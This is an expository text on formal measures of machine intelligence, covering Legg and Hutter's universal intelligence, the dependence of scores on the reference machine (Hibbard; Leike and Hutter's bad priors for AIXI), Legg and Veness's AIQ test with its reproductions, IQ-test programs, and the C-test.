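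### Hibbard's proposition

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard used a similar trick against universal intelligence. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a two-page conference paper from 2009, proved that for any environment $\mu$ and any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a reference machine on which every agent $\pi$ satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon$$

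In other words, an agent's universal intelligence is half its expected reward in the one chosen environment, plus a remainder smaller than $\varepsilon$. To build the machine, Hibbard starts with an ordinary one, picks a whole number $n$ large enough that $2^{-n}$ is less than $\varepsilon$, and sets three rules:

- The program "1" runs the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between one and $n$ zeros, followed by a 1, never finishes.
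- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs whatever comes next on the ordinary machine.

The chosen environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs $n+1$ zeros in front of its program, so the combined weight of these environments is less than $\varepsilon$. With $n = 10$, that total is less than 0.001.

If the tester chooses the third environment in the worked example, the specialist scores about 0.5 and the generalist about 0.1. The specialist now leads by five to one after trailing by nearly six to one, although neither agent has changed. If the tester chose chess instead, Deep Blue would outscore any agent that played chess noticeably worse, whatever else that agent could do.

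Hibbard's machine is contrived, but the proposition shows that the choice of reference machine must be restricted somehow. Legg and Hutter had only discussed such a restriction as a possibility. Hibbard adds that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. A lucky first move in a simple environment can therefore give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger one cannot make up by doing well in very difficult environments.

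### Equal weights and heavier weights for hard questions

Weighting all environments equally avoids favouring any of them, but it is possible only if there are finitely many. In his extended version (2008), Hibbard therefore considers a finite set and proves that, under certain conditions, equal weighting gives every agent the same score.

Every agent's score equals the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1, under the following conditions. Each environment has a finite number of internal states and involves no chance. The sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite. An environment never returns to a state it has left, and the test ends before it runs out of new ones. All environments with the same number of states have the same weight.

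The proof pairs environments. If one environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent presses "left" in a certain state, the set also contains an environment that is identical except that it gives 0 at that point. The state can occur only once, so nothing in the agent's earlier experience distinguishes the two environments. An agent that has been rewarded for pressing "left" ten times in a row has therefore learned nothing about the eleventh press, because half of the environments that fit its history will reward the press and half will not.

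Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition about states because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever repeating one exactly. People cope because they recognise situations similar to earlier ones, which helps only if similar situations tend to have similar results. A measure that distinguishes between agents therefore has to favour environments with some kind of regularity, and somebody has to decide which kind.

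Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments deserve the most weight, a point he kept in the conference paper although the reviewers had discouraged it. Occam's razor favours short programs when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations. In the universal intelligence formula, however, the programs are the environments used to test the agent. Longer programs are harder tests, so arguably they should count for more.

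This argument has some force, but a long program does not always make a hard question. Legg and Hutter, for example, describe a complex environment that always gives full reward. Hibbard also acknowledges a mathematical obstacle, which is that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually fall towards zero. The extended version avoids this by setting upper and lower limits on the number of states, which leaves a finite set in which more complex environments can have more weight.

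The table shows how the generalist and the specialist rank under five sets of weights. The last row swaps the original weights of the simplest and the most complex environments.

| Weighting | First environment | Second | Third | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original complexities | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 0.166 | 0.029 |
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| Third environment shortened to 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.216 | 0.278 |
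| Hibbard's machine | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1/2 | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| More weight for complexity | 1/1,024 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.066 | 0.253 |

The equal weights do separate the two agents here, because three hand-picked environments are nothing like the complete set that Hibbard's proof requires.

A tester can give hard questions a larger role without changing the definition. *AI Evaluation* (2014) recommends choosing questions at levels of difficulty where the results will be informative, since questions that are too easy or too hard for a system reveal little about it. This makes a test more efficient, but someone still has to decide how much each level of difficulty counts in the final score.

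### AIXI at the bottom of the scale

Hibbard noticed that changing the machine could even put another agent above AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) went much further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their results are especially notable because Hutter had invented AIXI and co-written the formula.

AIXI's prior is the set of weights it gives to possible environments before it has observed anything. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any fixed rule of behaviour that a program can carry out. It gives a large weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it.

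Suppose the trap has weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture of environments has weight 0.005. AIXI then starts by assigning a probability of about 99% to being in the trap. As long as it obeys the rule, the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so this probability doesn't change. AIXI therefore expects breaking the rule to earn at most about 1% of the maximum reward, and it will keep obeying whenever it expects obedience to earn more than that.

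A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a poor rule. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task rewards correct predictions of a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns a third of the possible reward, while an agent that guesses at random earns half.

Leike and Hutter drew three conclusions about universal intelligence, each of which depends on a specially chosen prior:

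- If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a terrible rule and the tester scores it on an ordinary machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- If AIXI has an ordinary prior, the tester can rig the measure instead, by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while other agents score almost 1.
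- Any agent that a program can implement, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some prior.

These results also weaken the theorems that seemed to support ranking AIXI highest. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but this no longer distinguishes AIXI because Leike and Hutter proved the same of every agent. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first forever from the point where their actions first differ and gives the second nothing after that. Hutter's theorem about eventually optimal behaviour requires a set of environments in which a single agent can become optimal in every one, and the set of all computable environments is too varied for that.

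A sensible prior would not fully solve the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents Laurent Orseau's proof that, whatever its prior, AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments. At some point AIXI calculates that its current strategy is good enough that further exploration is not worthwhile, so it never finds a better option that appears later.

The results show that an agent's universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, so it is not an absolute property like mass. A score is meaningful only if the tester names the machine, and AIXI is the most intelligent agent only on the machine used to define it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors among the reasons AIXI may not learn to act optimally.

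Once a tester has fixed the machine, two agents tested on it still have well-defined scores and the tester can repeat the comparison, so Leike and Hutter's results do not show that the formula is useless in that case. The results also do not show that reasonable machines disagree much, because Leike and Hutter built the bad priors around the rule or agent they wanted to favour.

Sequence prediction also still works when the machine changes. The complexity of the sequence limits the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to that limit. A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so it can hold a false belief about the other actions forever.

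### The search for a natural machine

The most common reply is that testers should use a simple or natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting its number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest states. Such a limit would exclude a machine with a complicated environment built into it. But counting states requires a standard way of describing machines, and a different standard could select a different machine.

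Another idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a trusted one. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the trusted machine. A limit on translator length could also exclude a machine that favours a complicated rule while admitting one that favours a simple, bad rule. By Leike and Hutter's figures, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must describe the rule that AIXI is to obey, but a rule such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

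Müller tried to avoid any human choice by ranking machines according to how easily they can imitate one another. In the coin-toss example, the rigged machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. Müller imagined a random walk that moves from each machine to machines it can imitate, more often to those it imitates easily. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could count as the natural ones.

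Müller proved that the walk never settles. There are endless chains of machines, each very likely to pass control to the next, so the walk can drift away and never return. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus, because each one imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

Some restricted families of machines do have a stable pattern, but then somebody must choose the family. Müller also gives a reason to expect every similar attempt to fail. Any machine's outputs can be renamed so that it prints a complicated string wherever it used to print a simple one, and nothing in the mathematics makes the original names better than the new ones. Any solution would have to overcome this problem, though Müller proved failure only for this particular approach.

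*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the formula, but found that scores behaved sensibly on the one simple language it tried. Such evidence seems the best available defence of using simple reference machines. If several simple languages, chosen before anyone has seen the results, rank a set of agents in the same order, the choice among those languages doesn't matter much for those agents.

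### Training before the test

Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, suggested to Legg that agents keep what they learn from one test environment to the next. A capable agent could then adapt to whichever reference machine the tester chose.

Training would reduce the advantage of an agent that happened to start with the right assumptions. It would help AIXI overcome a bad prior only if a trainer controlled the exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent like AIXI can learn to act optimally from a history in which a different policy has explored enough. Left to itself, AIXI with a dogmatic prior would spend the training period obeying its rule. The trainer would have to force it to try other actions, and would have to restart the environment whenever one of them led to a permanent loss of reward.

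Even perfect training doesn't change how much each environment counts toward the score. On Hibbard's machine, one environment would still determine nearly the whole score, so the tester would learn only which agent can be trained to do best in that environment.

### Weights that resemble the real world

Hibbard preferred to give up some abstraction. In the extended version, he proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting minimum and maximum program lengths. Numbers matter because an agent can recognise that 20.1 is close to 20.2, whereas it can only tell that two arbitrary symbols differ. Short programs that use arithmetic tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, like much of the physical world. Hibbard thought the usefulness of a measure depended mainly on how its weighting "abstracts from our world".

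Other agents are also part of the real world. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) discusses the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which is meant to include them through simulated evolution. It begins with randomly generated environments and agents, and agents that perform well become more common in later generations. An environment's weight therefore comes to reflect the kinds of agents likely to live in it. However, the first generation depends on a choice of reference machines. To approximate later generations, testers would add agents of known intelligence, so they would need a working intelligence test before they could build this one.

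Realistic weights suit tracking progress towards AGI better than the other replies do, because AGI is defined by the tasks people can do. But a measure that uses them can no longer be described as independent of human concerns. Two testers could reasonably disagree about how much arithmetic, conversation or navigation should count, and could therefore rank different systems first.

### Objections to Occam's razor

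In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the principle behind the weights. They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They point out that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature, as when particles form molecules and galaxies, and people form families and nations.

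They accept that machine-learning researchers can have practical reasons to prefer simple models, which may need less computation or predict new data better. Neither reason requires the world itself to be simple. They also complain that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently.

The charge of vagueness is fair only for the choice of reference machine, where Müller found no neutral answer. Once the machine is fixed, the formula is not vague, because Kolmogorov complexity is then exact. The criticism of scientists who pick a single hypothesis doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits its observations.

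Their main objection is harder to answer. As Hibbard noted, the weights have to shrink eventually because there are infinitely many environments. But this does not justify halving the weight for each extra bit, and it does not fix the order of the first thousand environments, which may determine most of the score.

Dominitz and Manski instead begin with a rule from decision theory that needs no probabilities. It rejects an option if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. On a finite list of tasks, the rule can settle some comparisons, because an agent that does better on every task ranks higher whatever the weights. It cannot rank the generalist against the specialist, because each does better on some tasks. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, it cannot rank any agents over all computable environments.

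### Whether there is a common scale

All these proposals assume that one can add up rewards from different environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes a school of thought it calls pluralism, whose followers reject this assumption. They hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and setting, and that there is no common scale for ranking them.

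One of its examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles block the route and landmarks are more useful. A realist, who believes in a single universal capacity, would reply that ants and people are solving the same problem of planning a path, with different degrees of success. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose, and that the ant and the person face different problems.

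If pluralists are right, a better reference machine would not help, because the mistake is treating a score of 0.5 in one environment as equal to 0.5 in another. But the paper acknowledges a serious problem with their view. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

The paper also describes intermediate positions, such as believing in a universal capacity but testing each ability separately because nobody yet has a workable universal measure. Separate results are enough to identify a clear case of superintelligence, since a system that beats the best humans at virtually every task also scores higher than they do under any weighting spread widely across the tasks. A single score is more contentious when a system is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, because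 the weights determine whether it scores above or below them.

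## Legg and Veness's test on randomly generated programs

Legg and Joel Veness, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, approached the choice of reference machine experimentally. They picked one simple machine, built a test on it and checked whether the test ranked a set of agents in a sensible order. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), although it is not a quotient.

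Legg had described an early version of the test at a conference in August 2010. In *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the talk, Bayesian Investor hoped for a graph of the best program's AIQ in each year, which would show when machines were likely to overtake people. That comparison would need human scores, but Legg implied that a person would take a long time to complete the test.

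### Environments written in BF

The choice of programming language affects which environments are common. Legg and Veness give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments that are easy to describe with lists have short Lisp programs, so an agent that handled lists well would have an advantage. They also consider a complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would make the test more like the real world, but the machine would be far harder to develop.

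Legg and Veness chose BF, a minimal language with eight commands. BF accepts a random string of symbols as a program, while almost any other language would reject it as an error. A BF program moves along a row of cells, each holding a number, and changes the numbers as it goes. They added a command that produces random numbers, so that environments could involve chance.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
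| `>` and `<` | Move one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Raise or lower the number in the current cell by 1 |
| `,` | Read the next input into the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell's number as output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands in between for as long as the current cell is not zero |
| `%` | Put a random number in the current cell (the added command) |
| `#` | End the program |

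In the main tests, each cell held a whole number from 0 to 4, and increasing a 4 by 1 returned it to 0. The agent's action is the program's input. The first number the program writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the second is the observation.

The program `,..`, for example, reads the agent's action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. Action 4 earns +100 every time, so the agent only has to find that action and repeat it. The program `,>..` reads the action, moves to an empty cell and writes that cell's zero twice, so the reward is −100 whatever the agent does.

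### The procedure

A tester who wants to measure an agent's AIQ can follow these steps:

1. Draw symbols at random until the end symbol comes up. Draw one extra bit, which decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward.
2. Delete pairs of commands that do nothing, such as `+-`, `><` and `[]`. Discard the program if it has no command to read input or none to write output.
3. In each cycle, give the program the agent's latest action, followed by its earlier ones, and run it. Stop the program for that cycle if it tries to write more than a reward and an observation.
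4. Discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle.
5. After a fixed number of cycles, called an episode, record the agent's average reward per cycle.
6. Repeat with many programs (Legg and Veness used 10,000 for most agents) and average the results.

The 1,000-step limit is there because some programs run forever, and no method can identify all of them in advance. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit and produced output in every cycle.

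The extra bit in step 1 gives the scale a natural zero. On average, an agent that acts at random loses from the reversed version of a program exactly what it gains from the original, so its AIQ is zero. An environment like `,>..` gives a reward of −100 in one version and +100 in the other, so on average it adds nothing to any agent's score. This partly answers the complaint that a test drawn from simple environments would contain many that every agent finds easy. Environments where actions make no difference no longer raise every agent's score, though they still take up testing time.

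They do lower the highest score an agent can reach, which must be well under 100. An AIQ of 50 therefore doesn't mean that an agent earned half of what was possible. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, lists the gap between the theoretical and achievable maximums among the difficulties in interpreting AIQ scores.

Legg and Veness used a fixed-length episode in place of the universal intelligence formula's limit on total reward, because a tester can't tell whether a random program obeys that limit. They could have discounted later rewards instead, but that would give the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has learned the most, so they counted every cycle equally.

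### Why the test needs no explicit weights

The formula for the estimate is a plain average:

$$\mathrm{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{V_1 + V_2 + \cdots + V_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs drawn, and $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on are the rewards that agent $\pi$ earned in a single episode with each successive program. The formula omits Legg and Hutter's factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ because the random draw already favours short programs.

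Suppose the tester generates programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 3-bit program has a probability of 1/8, and a particular 10-bit program 1/1,024. In 10,000 draws, the first should come up about 1,250 times and the second about ten times. Each appearance counts once in the average, so the shorter program already has more influence, in the proportion the formula requires. Multiplying each score by the program's weight as well would count simplicity twice.

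This technique of estimating an average from random draws is called Monte Carlo sampling. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had already proposed it for an intelligence test that both people and machines could take, and Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed applying it to games.

Sampling also avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity, or even a computable substitute. For the C-test, establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. With AIQ, a tester samples a program and runs it. The drawback is that the tester knows the length of that program but not whether a shorter one would produce the same environment. If several programs produce the same environment, they all add to its weight, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula only the shortest one matters.

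Complex environments influence the score more than one might expect. If all ten symbols in the table are equally likely, each extra symbol makes a particular program ten times less likely but allows nine times as many programs, since any of the nine commands can fill the extra place. The total probability of all programs of a given length therefore falls by only 10% per symbol, before the tester discards any. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs, they found that programs of 20 symbols or more had a significant share of the probability.

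### Getting a precise score with less computing

Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many draws, and some agents are slow to run even once. Legg and Veness sped up the test roughly tenfold by running programs on several processor cores at once. They also used three statistical techniques to get the same precision from fewer runs.

The first, stratified sampling, sorts the programs into groups and runs more tests in the groups where results vary most. Suppose short programs make up 40% of the probability and an agent's rewards in them have a standard deviation of 10, while long programs make up 60% and have a standard deviation of 50. The runs are best divided in the ratio 0.4 × 10 to 0.6 × 50, so about 12% should go to short programs. The tester then averages each group separately and weights the averages by 40% and 60%, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

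Legg and Veness grouped programs by length and by whether they contained certain patterns of symbols, and their software adjusted the share of programs it sampled from each group as results came in. For one agent, it cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and sampled more programs of 20 to 40 symbols instead. This method, called stratified sampling, made the test about four times as fast.

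The second technique, common random numbers, tests two agents on the same programs. With separate samples, one agent might score higher just because its programs were easier. For example, if each score has a variance of 1 and sharing programs gives the scores a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference falls from 2 to 0.2. This matters most to a developer deciding whether a small change has improved an agent.

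The third uses antithetic pairs, which are pairs of runs whose errors tend to cancel. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed ones. This helped greatly with the random agent, whose gains in one run tend to match its losses in the other, but the improvement for other agents was typically less than a factor of 1.5.

### The agents and their ranking

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the lowest AIQ to the highest in episodes of 100,000 cycles:

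- **Random** chooses every action at random.
- **Freq** tracks the average reward for each action and usually takes the best one, ignoring its observations.
- **Q(0)** uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, including the rewards likely to come later.
- **Q(λ)** also passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led up to it.
- **HLQ(λ)** is similar, but automatically adjusts how strongly each new result changes its estimates.
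- **MC-AIXI** is a computable approximation of AIXI.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, made AIXI practical by replacing both of its main parts. MC-AIXI replaces the set of every computable environment with a mixture of simpler models that use only recent history, up to a limit called the context depth. AIXI also considers every possible future, which is also impractical. With five possible actions, five observations and five rewards, each cycle has 125 combinations, so there are nearly two million possible futures over three cycles and about 30 billion over five. MC-AIXI instead simulates a limited number of futures, concentrating on actions that have looked promising while still trying others.

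In shorter episodes all the agents scored lower, because they had less time to learn. The ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which lost its lead. Its complex model of the world seemed to take longer to learn, and Legg and Veness's first attempts to make it score as well in short episodes failed. An agent's AIQ is therefore meaningful only when the episode length is also given.

Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's settings in episodes of 50,000 cycles. Increasing the number of simulated futures per decision consistently raised its score. Increasing the context depth helped only up to a depth of about 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure the improvement stopped there. They suggested that greater depth might help in longer episodes.

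### How much the ranking proves

The agents ranked as researchers would have predicted, but part of that ranking was almost guaranteed. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and Legg and Veness searched for each agent's best settings, so Q(λ) could hardly have scored lower except by chance. The gap between Freq and the Q-learning agents is better evidence, because it shows that using observations and planning for later rewards improves scores in these environments.

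MC-AIXI's first place is harder to interpret because Veness helped design both the agent and the test, and both derive from Hutter's theory. After the 2010 talk, Bayesian Investor asked whether the environments were heavily biased towards what MC-AIXI does well. MC-AIXI's poor results in short episodes show that the test doesn't automatically favour it, but they don't rule out some bias in long episodes.

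Legg and Veness also checked whether small changes to the machine would alter the ranking. They tried cells with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, longer observations, a higher computation limit, and putting the observation before the reward in the output. The results were qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. This is mildly reassuring, given Hibbard's objection that a badly chosen machine can distort the scores. But all of these machines are versions of BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only "one data point" on whether other simple machines would give similar results.

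It is also unclear what ability the more complex environments measure. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of programs and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. By 30 symbols, many environments seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them. In 2010, Legg had reported on a person who tried a small part of the test. Some of the environments were easy for this person, but others were very challenging or impossible to make sense of. A high AIQ shows that an agent can find patterns in such environments, but it is weak evidence that the agent could do the tasks people care about.

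A good average can also hide failures in rare environments. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a program approximating an ideal predictor can fall slightly short of it on average over all environments but far short in a single improbable one. If that environment has a probability of 1/1,000, the extra error there can be on the order of 1,000 times the average shortfall. The theorem concerns sequence prediction, so it applies to AIQ only by analogy, but sampling creates a similar problem. An environment with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws, so an agent could fail in it completely without lowering its score.

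### Vadinský's reproduction

Ondřej Vadinský, at the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiments with newly generated programs. The table gives the reproduced scores minus the original ones, with margins of error, for three of the five episode lengths Vadinský tried.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
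| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents came within about a point of their original scores, which is good agreement for a test built from random programs. MC-AIXI's results differed more, possibly because its original settings were unknown. The agents still ranked in the same order by highest score.

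Vadinský then ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the versions that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8 points and those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5, so the test does reward planning. Among the versions that planned further ahead and gradually reduced their random exploration, those with a context depth of 8 averaged 51.9, while those with depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0. This supports Legg and Veness's suspicion of a plateau and counts against their suggestion that longer episodes would make greater depth worthwhile, at least up to 100,000 cycles.

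Settings made a large difference to the scores. One group of 16 combinations averaged 26.8, about 25 points below the best group. Vadinský found smaller differences between the agents' overall results than between versions of a single agent. Comparing two agents without carefully tuning both may therefore reveal more about their settings than their designs.

One result contradicted the original study. The agents' ranking changed when Vadinský increased the number of symbols, and with it the number of possible actions. Every agent's score fell except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell especially sharply. The agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to five symbols, in which case the machine itself explains less of the change. Making observations longer had little effect, as Legg and Veness had also found.

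The published version, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), judges the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. Vadinský suspects that the test might not be complex enough, because the differences between agents were small. Even so, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that AIQ was the most suitable practical test then available.

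### Neural networks and language models

Researchers have since used AIQ to test deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to learn from rewards. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared Q-learning with two such agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training. Their scores differed widely when training was short, because Q-learning started higher and PPO learned faster than VPG.

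Some low scores may reflect faulty software. According to its documentation, *AIQ-POA*, the code behind these two agents, has numerical errors that noticeably reduce their performance if they update after every ten steps. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the work to deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

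As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an AIQ score for a language model. One likely obstacle is the amount of computation required. Testing an agent on 10,000 programs for 100,000 cycles each takes a billion actions, and a language model would normally have to process text for every one. Even 1,000 cycles per program would take ten million actions. A model allowed to write code could avoid most of this computation by writing a small learning program to act for it, but the score would then largely measure that program.

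*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) uses programs for universal machines to generate training data for neural networks, exposing them to a broad range of patterns. A developer could likewise train an agent on AIQ's BF programs before testing it. The agent could not pass by memorising answers, because the supply of new programs is practically endless, but it might become good at BF environments without becoming much better at anything else.

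*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models write programs in BF and four other obscure programming languages. A model receives a short description of the language and a problem to solve, without web access or other tools, and its program must produce exactly the right output in six test cases. An agent taking the AIQ test, by contrast, never sees the test program and has to work out its behaviour from the rewards.

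*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, is closer to AIQ's purpose. It tests leading AI models on compression and prediction, using a measure based on the same mathematics of program length and designed not to depend on human questions.

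## Giving people and machines the same test

Legg and Veness published no human scores on AIQ, so developers can use it to compare programs with each other but not with people. The tests psychologists already gave to people were the obvious place to look for a shared scale.

### Programs that pass IQ tests

In *What is Artificial Intelligence? Psychometric AI as an Answer*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed defining an intelligent machine as one that excels at all the established, validated tests of human mental ability. They called this approach psychometric AI. They expected readers to find it "preposterously narrow", and answered that some of the tests are much richer than people think. The approach had a precedent in Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, the largest program written in Lisp in the mid-1960s, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests.

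*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) showed that a simple program could obtain respectable scores on standard IQ tests, although it clearly lacked general intelligence. The program had only about 960 lines of code, far fewer than Deep Blue, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012).

The result was not widely known. In 2011 Douglas Detterman offered, in the journal *Intelligence*, to have experts develop a new battery of tests for any computer whose makers wanted a real IQ score, though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that somebody had already taken up the challenge in 2003. Their reply is slightly unfair to Detterman, because programmers could not have studied his new tests in advance, as they can the standard ones.

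IQ tests assume that the test taker is a person. They measure a few skills, such as continuing a series of numbers, and psychologists infer the person's other abilities from the results. This works because people who are good at number series also tend to be good at learning and reasoning in general. The same correlation may not hold for a program, which may have been written only to solve number series. Sanghi and Dowe's program gave the right answers, but they were not evidence that it had any other ability.

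Test items made for people can even help a programmer. *An anthropomorphic method for number sequence problems* describes a program built on the assumption that every puzzle has a solution a person could find. The program can therefore quickly discard most candidate patterns as too hard for a person to work out.

Bringsjord and Schimanski's definition requires excellence on *all* validated tests, so a 960-line program for IQ tests does not refute it. The program still weakens the case for the definition, because psychologists validate each test on people. Adding more such tests makes it harder to write a special program for each one, but it does not show that a machine's scores mean what a person's would.

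### Letter series with a computed difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had taken a different approach in 1998 with their C-test (the C stands for comprehension). It looks like part of an IQ test, since the examinee must continue a series of letters. But a computer generates the series, and a formula gives their difficulty, whereas psychologists usually estimate difficulty from how many people fail an item.

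Kolmogorov complexity cannot supply the difficulty because nobody can compute it. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $t(p)$ is the number of steps the program takes to print $x$. Counting steps instead of seconds means that a faster computer doesn't make a series simpler. If a 20-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps, its total is 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints the same series in 8 steps has a total of 25 + 3 = 28, so it determines the complexity even though it is longer.

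Counting the time makes the measure computable. With Kolmogorov complexity, the tester can never rule out a short program that is still running, because it might eventually print the series. With Levin's measure, once the tester has a program with a total of 30, they can stop any 20-bit program that has run for more than 1,024 steps, because it can no longer beat that total.

The measure can also be read as the difficulty of finding the rule. Someone with no better method could try every program, giving shorter ones more time. This search finds a program $p$ after at most about $2^{l(p)} \times t(p)$ steps. The logarithm of that number is $l(p) + \log_2 t(p)$, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of steps the search may need.

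*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, reprints three items from the C-test. The last column gives one possible rule for solving each item.

| Complexity | Series | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | Move three letters forward each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | From the third letter, repeat a block of four (b, d, b, c), one letter later each time |

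As printed, the first two letters of the hardest series do not fit the rule. They would fit if a second b came right after the first, so a letter may be missing.

Such details matter because a series has infinitely many possible continuations, and a fair item needs one clearly simplest answer. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado required that the simplest rule explain every letter without exceptions and that no other rule of similar complexity predict a different continuation. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calls this property "unquestionability" and gives the example of a, b, b, c, c. The rule "write the $n$th letter $n$ times" predicts another c, while "write one a, then every later letter twice" predicts d. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test rejects the series. Showing more letters would eventually remove the ambiguity.

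This requirement also reduces dependence on the reference machine. If the best rule is much simpler than its rivals on one machine, a modest change of machine is unlikely to change the answer, though it may affect the difficulty.

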